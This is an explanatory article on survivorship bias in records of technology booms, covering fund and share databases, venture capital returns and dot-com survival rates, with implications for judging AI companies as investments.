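# Survivorship Bias and the Record of Winners and Losers in Technology Booms: What It Implies for AI Companies

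## What is survivorship bias, and what counts as winning from a boom?

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions about a whole group from only the members that lasted or succeeded. It can appear wherever failures go unseen, and statisticians have found it in records of damaged aircraft, mutual funds and trilobite fossils. In business history, it arises when companies rush into a new technology, many fail, and later generations remember the few that grew large.

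People who ask which AI companies will profit from the current boom often reason from survivors of earlier booms, especially Amazon, and leave out similar companies that failed. Amazon lost money for years while it spent heavily on growth. Its shares collapsed after 2000 but later rose far above their old peak and made patient shareholders rich, so some people argue that a loss-making AI company may do the same. *Bubbles and Crashes*, by Goldfarb and Kirsch, describes eToys, an online toy shop that followed the same plan to "get big fast". In February 2000 investors valued it at $7.7 billion, 35% more than the store chain Toys "R" Us, although its 1999 revenues were $30 million. Its shares fell from $86 to 9 cents, and it shut down in March 2001.

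The best-known illustration of the bias comes from the Second World War, when the mathematician Abraham Wald studied damage on planes that had returned from combat, knowing that planes hit in the worst places had not come back. In *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, a reprint of the wartime memoranda, Wald (1980) worked through a hypothetical mission in which the engines made up 27% of a plane's area but took only 19% of the hits on returning planes. He calculated that a single hit on an engine would down the plane 39% of the time, against 5% for the fuselage. Popular accounts add that Wald told the military to armour the engines. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found no such advice in the memoranda, though a wartime colleague, Allen Wallis, later confirmed the reasoning.

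Wald's calculation needed facts that no inspection of the returning planes could supply, namely how many planes had set out and how enemy fire spreads over a plane. The same holds for companies. Let R be the return on an investment in one company, E[R] the average return across every company that started, and E[R | survival] the average across those still operating at the end. Then:

bias = E[R | survival] − E[R]

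If a fraction p of the group survives, a line of algebra turns this into:

bias = (1 − p) × (E[R | survival] − E[R | failure])

The error therefore grows with the share of failures and with the gap between the returns of survivors and failures. If both groups had earned the same returns, leaving out the failures would not change the average.

In *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues measured the bias in 2,071 American share funds between 1962 and 1995, of which 1,346 were still operating at the end. The funds that disappeared had performed about 4% a year worse than the survivors. Leaving them out raised the average by only 0.07% a year in one-year samples, but by about 1% a year in samples longer than 15 years. The bias grows with the length of the sample because funds tend to close after poor performance over several years. Carhart and colleagues proved that it would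 not grow if funds closed after a single bad year. Even 1% a year is small compared with the bias among young companies, because a fund that closes usually returns most of its investors' money, while a start-up that fails often returns nothing.

### One hundred companies

Suppose an investor puts $1 million into each of 100 new companies and looks again some years later.

| Number of companies | Final value of each | Final value together |
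|---|---|---|
| 50 | $0 | $0 |
| 40 | $0.5 million | $20 million |
| 9 | $3 million | $27 million |
| 1 | $40 million | $40 million |
| **100** | | **$87 million** |

The investor paid $100 million and now holds $87 million, a loss of 13%. Someone who looks up only the 50 companies still in business sees $50 million turned into $87 million, a gain of 74%. A reader of business books, who hears mostly about the top ten, sees $10 million turned into $67 million, or 6.7 times the money. All three results are correct, but only the 13% loss is useful to someone who has to choose before the results are in. Half the group survives, the survivors gain 74% and the failures lose 100%, so the formula gives a bias of half of 174, or 87 percentage points.

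Even among the 50 survivors, 40 each lost half of what the investor had put into them. The single best company accounted for almost half of the final $87 million, and the other 99 together lost 53%. Returns like these are skewed, meaning that a few very large gains pull the average far above the typical result.

Skew can also leave the investor with a profit. If the best company had ended at $60 million instead of $40 million, the whole group would have gained 7%, although 90 of the 100 investments would still have lost money. So a high failure rate does not by itself show that buying the whole group was a mistake. A sceptic who counts only the bankruptcies will underestimate the group's return, the opposite error to that of an enthusiast who counts only Amazon.

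Choosing the group before looking at the results protects against both. A cohort is all the companies that met a stated condition at a stated date, such as every internet company that sold shares to the public in 1999, including those that later failed. A base rate is the share of a cohort that had a given outcome. In the example, the base rate for survival is 50%, and for at least tripling the money it is 10%. An investor can use the base rate as a starting estimate for one company, then raise or lower it on evidence about that company. The set of past cases that supplies the base rate is the reference class, and the choice of class can change the estimate a good deal. An AI company might belong with the dot-coms, with software start-ups in general, or with railways and other businesses that had to raise enormous sums before they earned much.

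Leaving out the failures also distorts judgements about what causes success. Goldfarb and Kirsch imagine a breeder who learns that most winners of the Triple Crown, a series of three American horse races, ate more oats and grains than vegetables. The finding is useless if the horses that finished last ate the same. "Get big fast" has the same problem as an explanation for Amazon's success, since eToys followed that strategy just as faithfully and failed. The effect of risk is especially easy to misjudge. Brown, Goetzmann and Ross (1995), in *Survival*, showed that a sample containing only securities that lasted will generally display a spurious relationship between risk and return. When many companies gamble and the losers drop out of the sample, gambling looks like good management because only the winners remain.

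### Booms, busts and bubbles

A boom is a period of fast-rising investment and share prices around a technology, and a bust is the fall that may follow it. Counting booms requires a threshold. Greenwood (2018) found 40 episodes since 1928 in which the share prices of an American industry rose by more than 100% within two years, both before and after subtracting the return on the overall market.

"Bubble" is harder to define. Financial economists traditionally use it for a price that has departed from fundamental value, meaning what all the future profits from an asset are worth today. Nobody can observe that value for a young company with a new technology, so whether any given episode qualifies is open to dispute. Eugene Fama, the economist most associated with the view that market prices are efficient, considers the word empty because nobody has formally defined it. Goldfarb and Kirsch use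 it only for booms and busts in which many novice investors bought in and an identifiable story about the technology attracted people. In *Boom and Bust*, Quinn and Turner define a bubble more simply, as a steep rise in price followed by a steep fall, whatever the reason. They borrow this definition from the economic historian Charles Kindleberger. The Economic History Society's *Speculative Bubbles in History* also treats Kindleberger's definition as often the most sensible choice.

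The dot-com boom was a bubble under that definition, whether or not its buyers were foolish. Quinn and Turner acknowledge that nobody can use the definition to identify a bubble with certainty until after the event. We therefore cannot use it to determine whether AI shares are in a bubble while they are still rising.

Large losses do not by themselves show that buyers behaved irrationally. A share cannot fall below zero but can rise many times over, so a buyer might reasonably pay a high price for a small chance of owning the next Apple. Goldfarb and Kirsch report this defence of dot-com prices and answer that it does not explain why bubbles become more likely when novices arrive. That is a fair objection to the theory as an account of all bubbles, but it does not show that any particular buyer was irrational. The investor with 100 companies overpaid slightly if the best of them ends at $40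 million and got a bargain if it ends at $60 million, and could hardly have known in advance which would happen.

### Three outcomes that people run together

A boom can "work out" because the technology succeeds, a given company survives, or that company's shareholders make money at the price they paid. The technology can succeed even if the company fails, and the company can survive without its shareholders making money.

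Suppose cheap home batteries succeed as a technology, and fifteen years later half of all houses have one. Alder, the first company to make them, borrowed to build a factory, could not repay the loan and went bankrupt in the fourth year. Its rival Birch is still in business and sells more batteries every year. Birch's shares cost $100 at the height of the boom and now trade at $40. Birch has paid $10 a share in dividends since then, so someone who bought at the peak has lost half their money even though the company is healthy. A larger firm bought a third company, Cedar, in the sixth year for $30 a share and folded it into its own operations. Cedar no longer exists, but investors who had paid $12 a share got back two and a half times their money.

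Birch has a real counterpart in the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), the leading American radio manufacturer and broadcaster of the 1920s. Goldfarb and Kirsch give its share price as $43 in January 1926, $568 at the peak in September 1929 and $15 in 1932. Someone who bought in early 1926 and sold at the peak multiplied their investment thirteenfold. Radio succeeded and RCA survived, but anyone who bought at the peak had to wait until the 1960s to break even, even after adjusting for dividends. By then, RCA made most of its money from television.

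### Why the purchase price decides the third outcome

Shareholder return is what a buyer at a stated date and price earned, including dividends. If a company pays no dividends, issues no new shares and will be worth $100 billion in ten years, an investor who buys in at a valuation of $10 billion ends up with ten times the money, a return of about 26% a year. At a starting valuation of $50 billion the money doubles, which is about 7% a year. At $100 billion the investor earns nothing, and at $200 billion the investor loses half the money. The company does equally well in every case, but the return depends on the purchase price. Issuing new shares lowers the return for existing holders. If a company's value and its number of shares both double, each share is worth the same as before.

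A high share price usually means that buyers already expect fast growth, so growth that only meets their expectations earns them no extra return. Jeremy Siegel, a finance professor, compared IBM with Standard Oil of New Jersey between 1950 and 2003, as Knowledge at Wharton reported. IBM grew much faster in revenue, dividends and earnings per share, but Standard Oil's shareholders earned 14.42% a year with dividends reinvested, against 13.83% for IBM's. Investors had paid on average about 27 times annual earnings for IBM shares and about 13 times for Standard Oil's. Standard Oil's dividends were also more than twice as large relative to its share price, so shareholders who reinvested them could buy more new shares.

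The comparison is easy to overstate, because IBM was also an excellent investment. On Siegel's figures, $1,000 in IBM grew to a little under $1 million, more than three times what the same sum earned in the stock market as a whole. Siegel also picked both companies with hindsight, and both are survivors, so the pair illustrates how the price paid affects returns but doesn't give a base rate. Broader evidence from the same research also favors lower prices. Portfolios of the S&P 500 shares with the lowest prices relative to earnings beat the index by almost 3% a year, while those with the highest trailed it by 2% a year.

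### Who can receive a windfall

A windfall is a gain from a boom far larger than the normal return on the money invested, and any claim about one should say who received it. Founders' shares cost them almost nothing, so founders can become rich if they sell in time, even if later buyers lose money. Employees may also receive shares, in addition to wages that rise during a boom. Early investors, such as venture capital funds, buy shares before the public can, usually at far lower prices than later shareholders pay on the stock exchange.

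Much of what one of these groups gains comes from another. Warren Buffett, the chairman of the investment company Berkshire Hathaway, made this point a few months before the dot-com crash in *Mr. Buffett on the stock market* (Buffett and Loomis, 1999). He argued that owners can sell pieces of a business to each other at ever higher prices, but as a group they can never take out more than the business earns. If a founder sells at the peak, the windfall comes from the buyer. A well-timed sale also doesn't prove much about the seller, because, as Quinn and Turner note, it is often hard to tell investors who knowingly rode a bubble from those who got out by luck.

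Others can profit from a boom without owning shares during it. An acquirer can buy a bankrupt company's factories, cables or patents for a fraction of what they cost to build. Suppliers sell to all the contenders and can profit whichever one wins, although a large customer's failure may bankrupt them too. According to Goldfarb and Kirsch, nobody knew in the early 1920s which part of the radio business would be profitable. Department stores ran broadcasts to attract shoppers, RCA ran them to sell radio sets, and investors could put money into broadcasting, receivers or transmission equipment.

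Competition can turn a new technology into lower prices or better products, so customers can gain even when the companies' owners lose. Buffett's example was the car, which transformed American life while the number of US carmakers fell from at least 2,000 to three, and those three earned their investors poor returns. Quinn and Turner suggest that some bubbles benefit society by funding projects that a fully efficient market would have funded less. They note that many past bubbles accompanied transformative technologies such as railways, fibre optics and the internet.

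## How do failed companies drop out of the record?

The example of 100 companies assumed a complete list of them at the start and a known value for each investment at the end. Real records rarely start that early or continue that long. Companies and funds drop out of these records in several ways, and researchers have measured how much most of these ways distort the results.

### Funds and shares missing from databases

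The average return recorded for mutual funds in a past year can rise later, as weaker funds disappear from the record. Swedroe's *How Survivorship Biases Happen* reports a calculation by the data firm Lipper. The 568 share funds operating in 1986 returned an average of 13.4% that year. By 1996, 24% of them had disappeared, and the average 1986 return of those that remained was 14.7%. If each fund counts equally, the vanished funds must have returned an average of about 9.3% in 1986.

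Most funds that close merge into another fund. Of the 725 closed funds in the data of Carhart and colleagues, 417 merged and 258 liquidated. After a merger the investors own part of a different fund, so a researcher can lose track of what they earned. *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance* (Elton, Gruber and Blake, 1995) deals with this by following every fund that existed at the end of 1976 and using the terms of each merger to calculate investors' returns. Carhart and colleagues could find no returns for 53 of their closed funds, often because the funds were too small to appear in any published source, and they warn that their figures probably understate the bias.

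Missing funds can also make luck look like skill. Even if all managers are equally able, those who take big risks and survive will tend to have won two years in a row. Brown, Goetzmann, Ibbotson and Ross (1992), in *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies*, showed with numerical examples that this effect could be strong enough to explain the evidence that past performance predicts future performance. In actual fund data, however, Carhart and colleagues found that looking only at survivors made performance seem less persistent. Funds tend to close only after several bad years, so a fund with a poor first year stays in the sample only if later years make up for it. How missing failures distort the patterns in a sample therefore depends on why they dropped out.

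Databases of listed shares usually keep the failed companies but may lack their final loss. An exchange delists a share, ending trading there, when the company goes bankrupt, breaks the exchange's rules or is bought. Most research on American shares uses data from the Center for Research in Security Prices (CRSP). *The Delisting Bias in CRSP Data* (Shumway, 1997) reports that correct final returns were missing for most shares delisted since 1962 for bankruptcy or other negative reasons. These delistings generally came as surprises, so earlier prices did not already reflect the loss. Shumway used prices from the over-the-counter market, where dealers trade shares outside an exchange, and found that the missing losses were large.

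The problem was serious on Nasdaq, where most dot-com companies listed their shares. Shumway and Warther (1999), in *The Delisting Bias in CRSP's Nasdaq Data*, estimated that using a return of −55% in place of the missing figures corrects the bias. Someone who paid $10 for a share that last traded on Nasdaq at $2 appears to have lost 80%. A further fall of 55% reduces the share's value to 90 cents and brings the loss to 91%. If 4% of a portfolio's holdings leave the exchange this way in one year, ignoring the final fall overstates that year's return by 2.2 percentage points.

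Earlier researchers had found that small companies on Nasdaq earned higher returns than large ones. After correcting the data for missing losses, Shumway and Warther found no evidence of this advantage. Small companies presumably failed more often, so omitting the losses inflated their measured returns the most.

The correction is still in use. A guide by Hillert (2025), *Information on the preprocessed CRSP data set*, describes a version of the data that runs to December 2024. This version uses CRSP's delisting return when available. If that return is missing and the reason for delisting calls for a correction, it substitutes a return of −55% for Nasdaq shares and −30% for shares on the New York and American exchanges. These figures are averages, so they are more suitable for studying hundreds of companies than a single one.

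### Private companies that rarely have a price

A listed share gets a new price every trading day, but a private company gets one only when it raises money, lists its shares or finds a buyer. All three are more likely when the company is doing well. Cochrane (2005), in *The risk and return of venture capital*, imagines that every start-up goes public as soon as its value has grown tenfold. Every recorded return would then be tenfold, even if most start-ups were worthless.

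The timing of the listings would still contain information. If 10% of the start-ups went public in the first year, the top 10% of first-year results must be at least tenfold. Cochrane built a statistical model on this idea, in which a company's value changes by a random percentage each quarter. Companies with higher values are more likely to raise money, list or find a buyer, while those with lower values are more likely to close. Cochrane then searched for the average growth rate and the spread of growth rates that best fitted both the known returns and the ages at which companies reached each outcome.

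The data covered 16,613 financing rounds at 7,765 American companies from 1987 to June 2000. Where a round ended in a public listing or an acquisition at a known price, the average return was 698%. The corrected average for all rounds was 59% a year. The gap between these figures somewhat overstates the bias, because 698% is the total gain from investment to exit, often over several years, while 59% is an annual rate.

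Even 59% a year is far more than a typical investment earned. Cochrane also averaged the logarithms of returns, which gives much less weight to a few enormous gains. On that measure the corrected figure was 15% a year, about the same as the 15.9% for the S&P 500 index of large American companies. If log returns follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then:

average final value of $1 = e^(μ + σ²/2)

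With μ = 0 and σ = 1, half of investors get back less than they put in, yet the average gain is 65%. Cochrane estimated a standard deviation of 89% a year for individual start-ups, so a few very large successes produced most of the high average. The figures also leave out fees. Venture capital funds often take 2–3% of the money each year and 20–30% of the profits.

The fates of the financing rounds show how much of the record was missing:

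| Fate by June 2000 | Share of rounds | Share of rounds with a known return |
|---|---|---|
| Listed on an exchange | 21.4% | 16.1% |
| Acquired | 20.4% | 5.8% |
| Registered to list, but not yet listed | 3.7% | none |
| Still private | 45.5% | none |
| Out of business | 9.0% | no sale price |

Some of the companies still private may have been what Cochrane calls "living dead", in business only on paper. As a test, Cochrane treated every company still private in June 2000 as worthless and got broadly similar results. Excluding all data after 1997, including the height of the dot-com boom, did not change the results much either.

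The database itself favoured successes. Its compilers looked for a financing round that involved a sizeable venture capital fund and then searched for earlier rounds. Cochrane cites a comparison with 143 financings known in detail, which found that up to 15% of rounds were missing and that the database was more likely to include a company's valuation if the company later went public. For Yahoo, Cochrane's edition contained only the first round. The calculation therefore credited later investors' money to the earliest investors, which made an enormous return look even larger.

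Researchers agree more on the direction of this bias than on its size. Cochrane notes that another economist, Liang Peng, corrected the same basic data differently and found average compound growth of 55% a year, against Cochrane's 15%. *Risk and return characteristics of venture capital-backed entrepreneurial companies* (2014) used a more general model and found higher risk and, after allowing for stock market movements, markedly lower returns than previous studies had. *The New Risk and Return of Venture Capital* (2023) used machine learning to fill in missing valuations for 2010 to 2022. From nearly 120,000 observations, it estimated a corrected average return of around 38% a year. That is lower than Cochrane's 59%, but the two studies used different methods and covered different years, so the drop does not by itself mean that start-ups became worse investments.

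### Ventures that close before anyone registers them

Many records of new companies begin with a government register, a tax return or a credit agency's list. They omit the early history of every venture, and they omit entirely the ventures that close before reaching one of these sources. Statisticians call this left truncation. Suppose that 1,000 people start businesses on the same day, 400 give up before they register, and another 300 register but close within five years. The register contains 600 businesses, of which 300 survive, so the survival rate calculated from it is 50%, while the rate for all 1,000 businesses is 30%.

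Yang and Aldrich (2012), in *Out of sight but not out of mind*, measured the problem with a survey that looked for founders instead of companies. In 2005 its organisers screened 31,845 American adults, found 1,214 who were trying to start a business, and interviewed them again each year. By the last wave of interviews the paper used, only about half of the ventures had registered with a government agency, and about 10% were listed by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit information company that researchers often rely on. Ventures were on average 18 months old when they registered with the government and 62 months old when Dun & Bradstreet listed them. Listed ventures closed at 39% of the rate of unlisted ones, and at 47% of the rate of unlisted ones with similar revenues and profits.

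The survey had a milder form of the same fault. Half of the ventures were already more than a year old at the first interview, so the survey missed others that had started at the same time but already closed. Yang and Aldrich corrected for this by counting each venture as at risk of closure only from its age at the first interview. A venture that joined at 30 months therefore adds nothing to the estimated survival rate for the first 30 months. The correction lowered the estimated chance of survival, especially over the first 40 months. It also changed the estimates of what protects a business. Ventures that earned enough to cover their costs and pay their owners closed 77% less often than those with no revenue, but the estimate would have been 86% without the correction.

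These were mostly small businesses, including shops and one-person consultancies. A technology company that raises venture capital usually appears in some record much earlier. Ventures that close within months also tend to have spent little outside money, so left truncation distorts estimates of a founder's chances more than estimates of what shareholders earned.

### Acquisitions

The shareholders of an acquired company may have done very well, as Cedar's did in the battery example. An acquirer often pays more than the market price, so the final return in the CRSP data is positive in those cases. Other acquisitions are rescues at a low price, so a researcher who counts every acquisition as a success, or every one as a failure, misclassifies some.

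Cochrane's figures depend heavily on how acquisitions are counted. If they count as successes along with listings, 42% of financing rounds succeeded and 9% failed. If they count as failures, 21% succeeded and 29% failed. Cochrane knew the return on only about a quarter of the acquisitions, but reports that many lost money for the venture investors. Some listings did too. In 37 cases a listing, acquisition or new financing round implied a return of zero, and Cochrane reclassified these as companies that had gone out of business.

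Mergers of mutual funds are more often a sign of weakness. Carhart and colleagues found that funds that merged had trailed similar funds by an average of 0.19% a month, while liquidated funds had trailed similar funds by 0.45% and surviving funds had beaten them by 0.10%. Sales are rare among ordinary new businesses. Only 7 of the 648 founders who left their ventures in Yang and Aldrich's survey reported one.

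The method Elton and colleagues used for merged funds also works for acquired companies. A researcher records what the owners received and when, and compares it with what they had paid. The sale price of a private company is often secret, so the researcher may have to guess whether to count the company as a success or a failure.

### Stock markets that closed

Leaving out failures can distort estimates for whole countries too. Most long-run estimates of what shares earn come from the United States, whose stock market grew from nothing in 1792 to about half of the world's total value. *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century* (Jorion and Goetzmann, 1999) collected share price indexes for 39 markets, including some that war, revolution or expropriation had interrupted or closed for good. Between 1921 and 1996 American share prices rose by 4.3% a year after inflation, more than in any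 other country. The median for the other countries was 0.8%.

The closed markets account for little of that gap. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of an earlier draft, *A Century of Global Stock Markets* (1997), a world index that followed each market only since its last interruption rose 5.35% a year. When Jorion and Goetzmann added the earlier histories and assumed that each failed market lost half its value, the figure fell to 4.74%. Most of the distortion comes from treating the United States as typical when dozens of other markets, many still open, did much worse.

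Dimson, Marsh and Staunton (2006), in *The Worldwide Equity Premium*, object that Jorion and Goetzmann's indexes leave out dividends. Apart from the United States and Britain, only four of the markets had dividend records from before 1970. Over the long run, dividends contributed about as much as the whole equity premium, the extra return that shares earn over safe government debt, and they differed a good deal between countries. Dimson and colleagues therefore assembled returns including dividends for 17 countries from 1900 to 2005. They found that shares worldwide beat short-term government debt by 4.7% a year, so high returns were not peculiar to the United States. The objection weakens the comparison between countries, but it does not remove the selection problem. Dimson and colleagues regard the United States as an outlier, and they compare extrapolating from its stock market to predicting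 Microsoft's future share returns from its exceptional past. Their 17 countries are also fewer than half of the 36 stock markets active in 1900, by the economist Zvi Bodie's count.

Hindsight also distorted data within a single country. A widely used British index for 1919 to 1935 contained 30 shares that its compilers had chosen from the largest companies of 1935, which nobody could have identified in 1919. Correcting the index lowered the average annual equity premium for the period from 10.6% to 5.2%. An investor who expects new technology companies to match the returns that today's largest ones have made since going public makes the same mistake with far fewer companies.

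Shareholders can do badly even in a market that stays open. *Stocks for the Long Run?* (2021) gives the example of Japan, which had the world's largest stock market at the end of 1989. Over the next 30 years its shares lost 9%, or 21% after inflation.

### The opposite error

People can also remember spectacular failures and forget quiet survivors. The collapse of a company like eToys leads to headlines and court cases, and is later described in books about bubbles. A company that sells accounting software to a few hundred customers for twenty years leaves little for historians to notice. Failure rates estimated from memorable cases therefore tend to be too high.

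Researchers have debated for decades whether the usual claims about business failure are exaggerated. Yang and Aldrich list studies in which about 20% to 70% of new businesses survived for five years. One comparison of 21 developed countries found an average of 52%. Among 103 start-ups that made minicomputers, smaller, cheaper machines that competed with mainframes, about 67% lasted more than five years. Left truncation probably inflates some of these figures, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that almost every start-up soon fails. In Cochrane's data, only 9% of venture capital rounds had ended with the company going out of business, although many of the companies were young and the sample ended before most of the dot-com failures.

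Companies that survive quietly are not necessarily good investments. Yang and Aldrich cite a study of 1,547 American entrepreneurs that found many businesses performed poorly but kept going. Adding such businesses to the record raises the survival rate much more than it raises shareholders' returns. A founder's departure can also be mistaken for the company's closure. In Yang and Aldrich's survey, 13% of the founders who left said that other people were still working on the business.

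Bad luck can make failures look less able than they were, even when the record includes all of them. Suppose that every fund has an equal chance of gaining or losing 10% each year, for a true average of zero, and that funds which lose in the first year close. After two years, half of the funds have a lifetime average of −10%, a quarter have gained twice and average +10%, and the last quarter have gained once, lost once and average zero. The mean of these lifetime averages is −2.5%, although no manager lacked skill. It is below zero because funds that start with a loss close before a gain can raise their average, while funds that start with a gain stay open and may have a loss that lowers theirs. Averaging across all the fund-years gives the correct figure, zero.

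### Which way each route pushes an estimate

| Source of error | Estimated survival rate | Estimated return |
|---|---|---|
| A database drops companies or funds that closed | Too high | Too high |
| A delisted share's final loss is missing | No effect | Too high |
| Private companies have a price only after good news | Too high if dormant companies count as alive | Too high |
| A register begins after the earliest closures | Too high | Slightly too high |
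| Every acquisition counts as a success | Too high | Too high |
| Every acquisition counts as a failure | Too low | Too low |
| Only markets or companies that later became large are in the sample | Too high | Too high |
| Collapses are easier to remember than quiet survivors | Too low | Often too low |

Errors in opposite directions may not cancel out, because they can affect different parts of the same estimate. Someone who remembers Amazon, eToys and little else will probably underestimate how many dot-com companies survived and greatly overestimate how much the survivors earned for their shareholders.

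## How many dot-com companies survived, and what did their shareholders earn?

About half of the dot-com companies in the best available sample were still operating around five years after they started. In *Lessons of the Last Bubble*, in the magazine strategy+business, Laseter, Kirsch and Goldfarb write that people they asked informally usually guessed a failure rate of around 90%, and some said 98% or more. Shareholders did much worse than the companies, because the shares of surviving companies collapsed too.

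### 788 companies that asked one fund for money

The sample comes from the files of a venture capital fund in the north-eastern United States. The fund opened in 1999 with $75 million and had received 2,679 requests for money by 2002. A fund of that size turns down nearly all applicants, so its files include many companies that never raised any outside money. Kirsch and Goldfarb (2007) pointed out in *Small Ideas, Big Ideas, Bad Ideas, Good Ideas* that most earlier studies had covered only the small subset of companies financed by venture capital.

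Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller (2006) used 1,142 of these requests in *Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era?*, published in the Journal of Financial Economics in 2007. They kept the 1,003 companies that planned to earn money from the internet, then dropped 205 that never got beyond planning and ten with incomplete records. The remaining 788 had each built a website and had a product or service for sale. By the end of 2004, 412 had closed. The other 376, or 48%, were still offering their service, independently or as part of a company that had bought them.

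Small private companies rarely announce that they have closed, so the researchers had to work out the dates. If a company's website no longer loaded, they used the Internet Archive, which has stored copies of web pages since 1996, to find when it had disappeared. If a site still loaded but had not changed since the 1990s, they dated the closure to its last change. This rule probably placed some closures too early and counted some operating companies as closed. Another 63 companies had blocked access to both their current and archived pages. The researchers counted them all as closed and gave each a random closing date between 2000 and 2004.

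Changing two of these choices gives rough limits on the survival rate. Of the 376 survivors, 57 had sold themselves to another company. Goldfarb and colleagues tried to find out which sales were rescues but gave up because the press releases presented every one as good news. If all 57 count as failures, the survival rate falls to 40%. If the 63 companies with blocked websites were all alive, it rises to 56%. Neither extreme is likely, and both are well above the 10% that most people guess.

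The sample is also left-truncated, because companies that closed before the fund opened in 1999 could not write to it. Only four of the 412 closures happened before 2000. By the end of 2004, about 40% of the companies that started in 1998 or earlier had closed, compared with 50% of those that started in 1999, 65% of those from 2000 and 56% of those from 2001. Truncation has less effect on the figures for companies that started in 1999 or later, about 43% of which survived. Companies that started in 2000 closed at the highest rate, although they had a year less in which to fail than those that started in 1999.

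A single fund's applicants may also differ from other start-ups. Goldfarb and colleagues checked this by comparing the companies in the files that other venture funds had backed with venture-backed information technology companies in general. The two groups were similar in most respects, with some signs that the files contained weaker internet start-ups than usual, which would make the estimated survival rate too low. But only about a tenth of the applicants had such backing, so the check is weak evidence about the rest.

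### Comparison with cars, tyres, televisions and penicillin

Of the dot-coms still open at the start of each year, 6% closed in 2000, 15% in 2001, 15% in 2002, 13% in 2003 and 19% in 2004. Goldfarb and colleagues compared the average annual rate with exit rates in the early years of four other industries.

| Industry | Period | Average share closing each year |
|---|---|---|
| Dot-coms | 2000–2004 | 14% |
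| Cars | 1900–1909 | 15% |
| Cars | 1910–1919 | 18% |
| Tyres | 1905–1920 | 10% |
| Tyres | 1921 | 30% |
| Tyres | 1922–1931 | 19% |
| Televisions | 1950–1952 | 15% |
| Penicillin | 1943–1954 | 5.6% |
| Penicillin | 1955–1978 | 6.1% |

The dot-coms closed at about the same rate as companies in other new industries except penicillin, or a little more slowly. They were still riskier than ordinary manufacturers, about two-thirds of which survive for five years.

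The comparison is imprecise. The dot-com sample contains almost no companies that started after 2001, while the figures for the other industries include later arrivals. Goldfarb and colleagues calculated that ignoring television makers that entered after the industry's 1952 shakeout would at least double the measured exit rate. The dot-com exit rate is therefore probably too high, although counting acquired companies as survivors lowers it.

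Goldfarb and colleagues concluded from the high survival rate that the boom produced too few internet companies. In their model, each venture capitalist can see what kind of bet the others are making but not what they privately know. After enough large bets in a row (five in their worked example), the next investor ignores any private doubts and makes another. A few companies receive large investments, and potential competitors stay out because they believe the first company to get big will win. When the large bets fail, outside investors cannot tell which venture capitalists have learned from the mistake, so they stop funding all of them. Actual funding followed a similar pattern, with commitments to internet venture funds falling from $15.1 billion in the last quarter of 1999 to $283 million in the third quarter of 2001.

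The survival rate is weaker evidence for the theory, and Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that it is their only empirical support for the claim that there were too few companies. A simpler explanation for the survival rate is that a small website costs very little to keep open. Of the 376 survivors, only 61 ranked among the 100,000 most visited websites. The rest probably had fewer than 1,000 visits a day.

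### Did outside money help companies survive?

Companies that had raised more money did not clearly last longer.

| Outside equity raised | Companies | Still operating at the end of 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 478 | 47% |
| $8,200 to $1.1 million | 110 | 41% |
| $1.2 million to $9.2 million | 121 | 43% |
| $9.4 million to $25 million | 39 | 49% |
| More than $25 million | 40 | 67% |

Companies that started early survived more often whatever their funding, and few that started after 2000 raised as much as the 40 best-funded companies. Those 40 may therefore look safer partly because they started early. Goldfarb and colleagues separated the effects of funding and start date with a hazard model, which estimates how a company's characteristics affect its chance of closing in a given year if it has survived until then. A hazard ratio of 1 means a characteristic makes no difference to that chance,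 and 0.5 means it halves it.

They report a hazard ratio of 0.979 for the natural logarithm of funding. For a company with ten times as much funding as another, the ratio is therefore:

0.979^(ln 10) ≈ 0.95

If a company with $1 million in funding had a 14% chance of closing in a given year, a similar one with $10 million would have a 13.3% chance. This small difference could easily be random. Its z-statistic, which measures an estimate against its uncertainty, was 0.56, and researchers usually look for about 2. The paper's results table pairs the same z-statistic with a ratio of 1.019, which would mean that funding slightly raised the risk, but neither estimate differs measurably from no effect.

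Funding may still have helped. After the adjustment, the 40 best-funded companies closed at a rate about 32% lower than unfunded ones, but with only 40 companies in the group, the gap could be due to chance. Funding also came with investors who could shut a company down. CNNMoney's *The $1.7 trillion dot.com lesson* (2000) quotes the venture capitalist Fred Wilson describing "a triage" in which funds decided which of their companies were beyond saving. An owner with no outside investors could keep running a modest business that a venture fund would have closed to recover what it could from the assets.

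Goldfarb and colleagues estimated what investors earned from a sample of 138 companies that had each raised at least $3 million and together raised $2.92 billion. Half of the companies had closed, 52 were still private, and 17 had been sold or listed, which let investors cash out. Those 17 brought in an average of $72.6 million, or about $1.2 billion in total. Across the companies that had closed, been sold or listed, the internal rate of return, which is the yearly return after accounting for when money was paid in and taken out, was −44.5%.

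If each of the 52 private companies later brought in as much as the average of the 17, the return on the whole group would rise to 11.1% a year. That assumption is generous, as are some of the others. For one company, the researchers assumed that investors had sold at the peak price of $44, although the shares had since fallen below $1. They calculated that the group would have needed one company on the scale of Amazon, eBay or Yahoo, returning $10 billion, to reach a typical venture return of 27% a year. The 138 companies survived about as often as the rest of the sample, but none of them reached that scale.

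### Other counts of closures and survivors

Counts of failures made during the crash can't give a survival rate without the number of companies that existed at the start. Rovenpor's *Explaining the E-Commerce Shakeout* reports that almost 800 internet companies went out of business in 2000 and 2001. The research firm Webmergers counted about 5,000 that closed or were acquired between 2000 and 2003, so its figure is not a count of failures alone. *Tuning into the Digital Channel* (Kauffman and Wang, 2008) describes the Webmergers figure correctly in its introduction, but its abstract says that more than 5,000 companies "have failed".

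Studies that begin with a full list of the companies founded give results closer to those of Goldfarb and colleagues. Laseter, Kirsch and Goldfarb cite research on nearly 2,000 online marketplaces where businesses traded with each other. Of these, 55% stayed active for at least two years after the Nasdaq's low in September 2002. They add that only 39% of independent American restaurants lasted three years in the late 1990s.

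Two studies followed companies that had gone public. Cockburn and Wagner (2007), in *Patents and the Survival of Internet-related IPOs*, traced 356 internet and software companies that listed on Nasdaq between February 1998 and August 2001. Kauffman and Wang traced 130 companies that earned at least 90% of their revenue online and listed between 1996 and 2005.

| Study | Date of count | Still listed | Merged or acquired | Failed |
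|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cockburn and Wagner, 356 companies | March 2005 | 36.8% | 38.2% | 25.0% |
| Kauffman and Wang, 130 companies | Mid-2006 | 32.3% | 48.5% | 19.2% |

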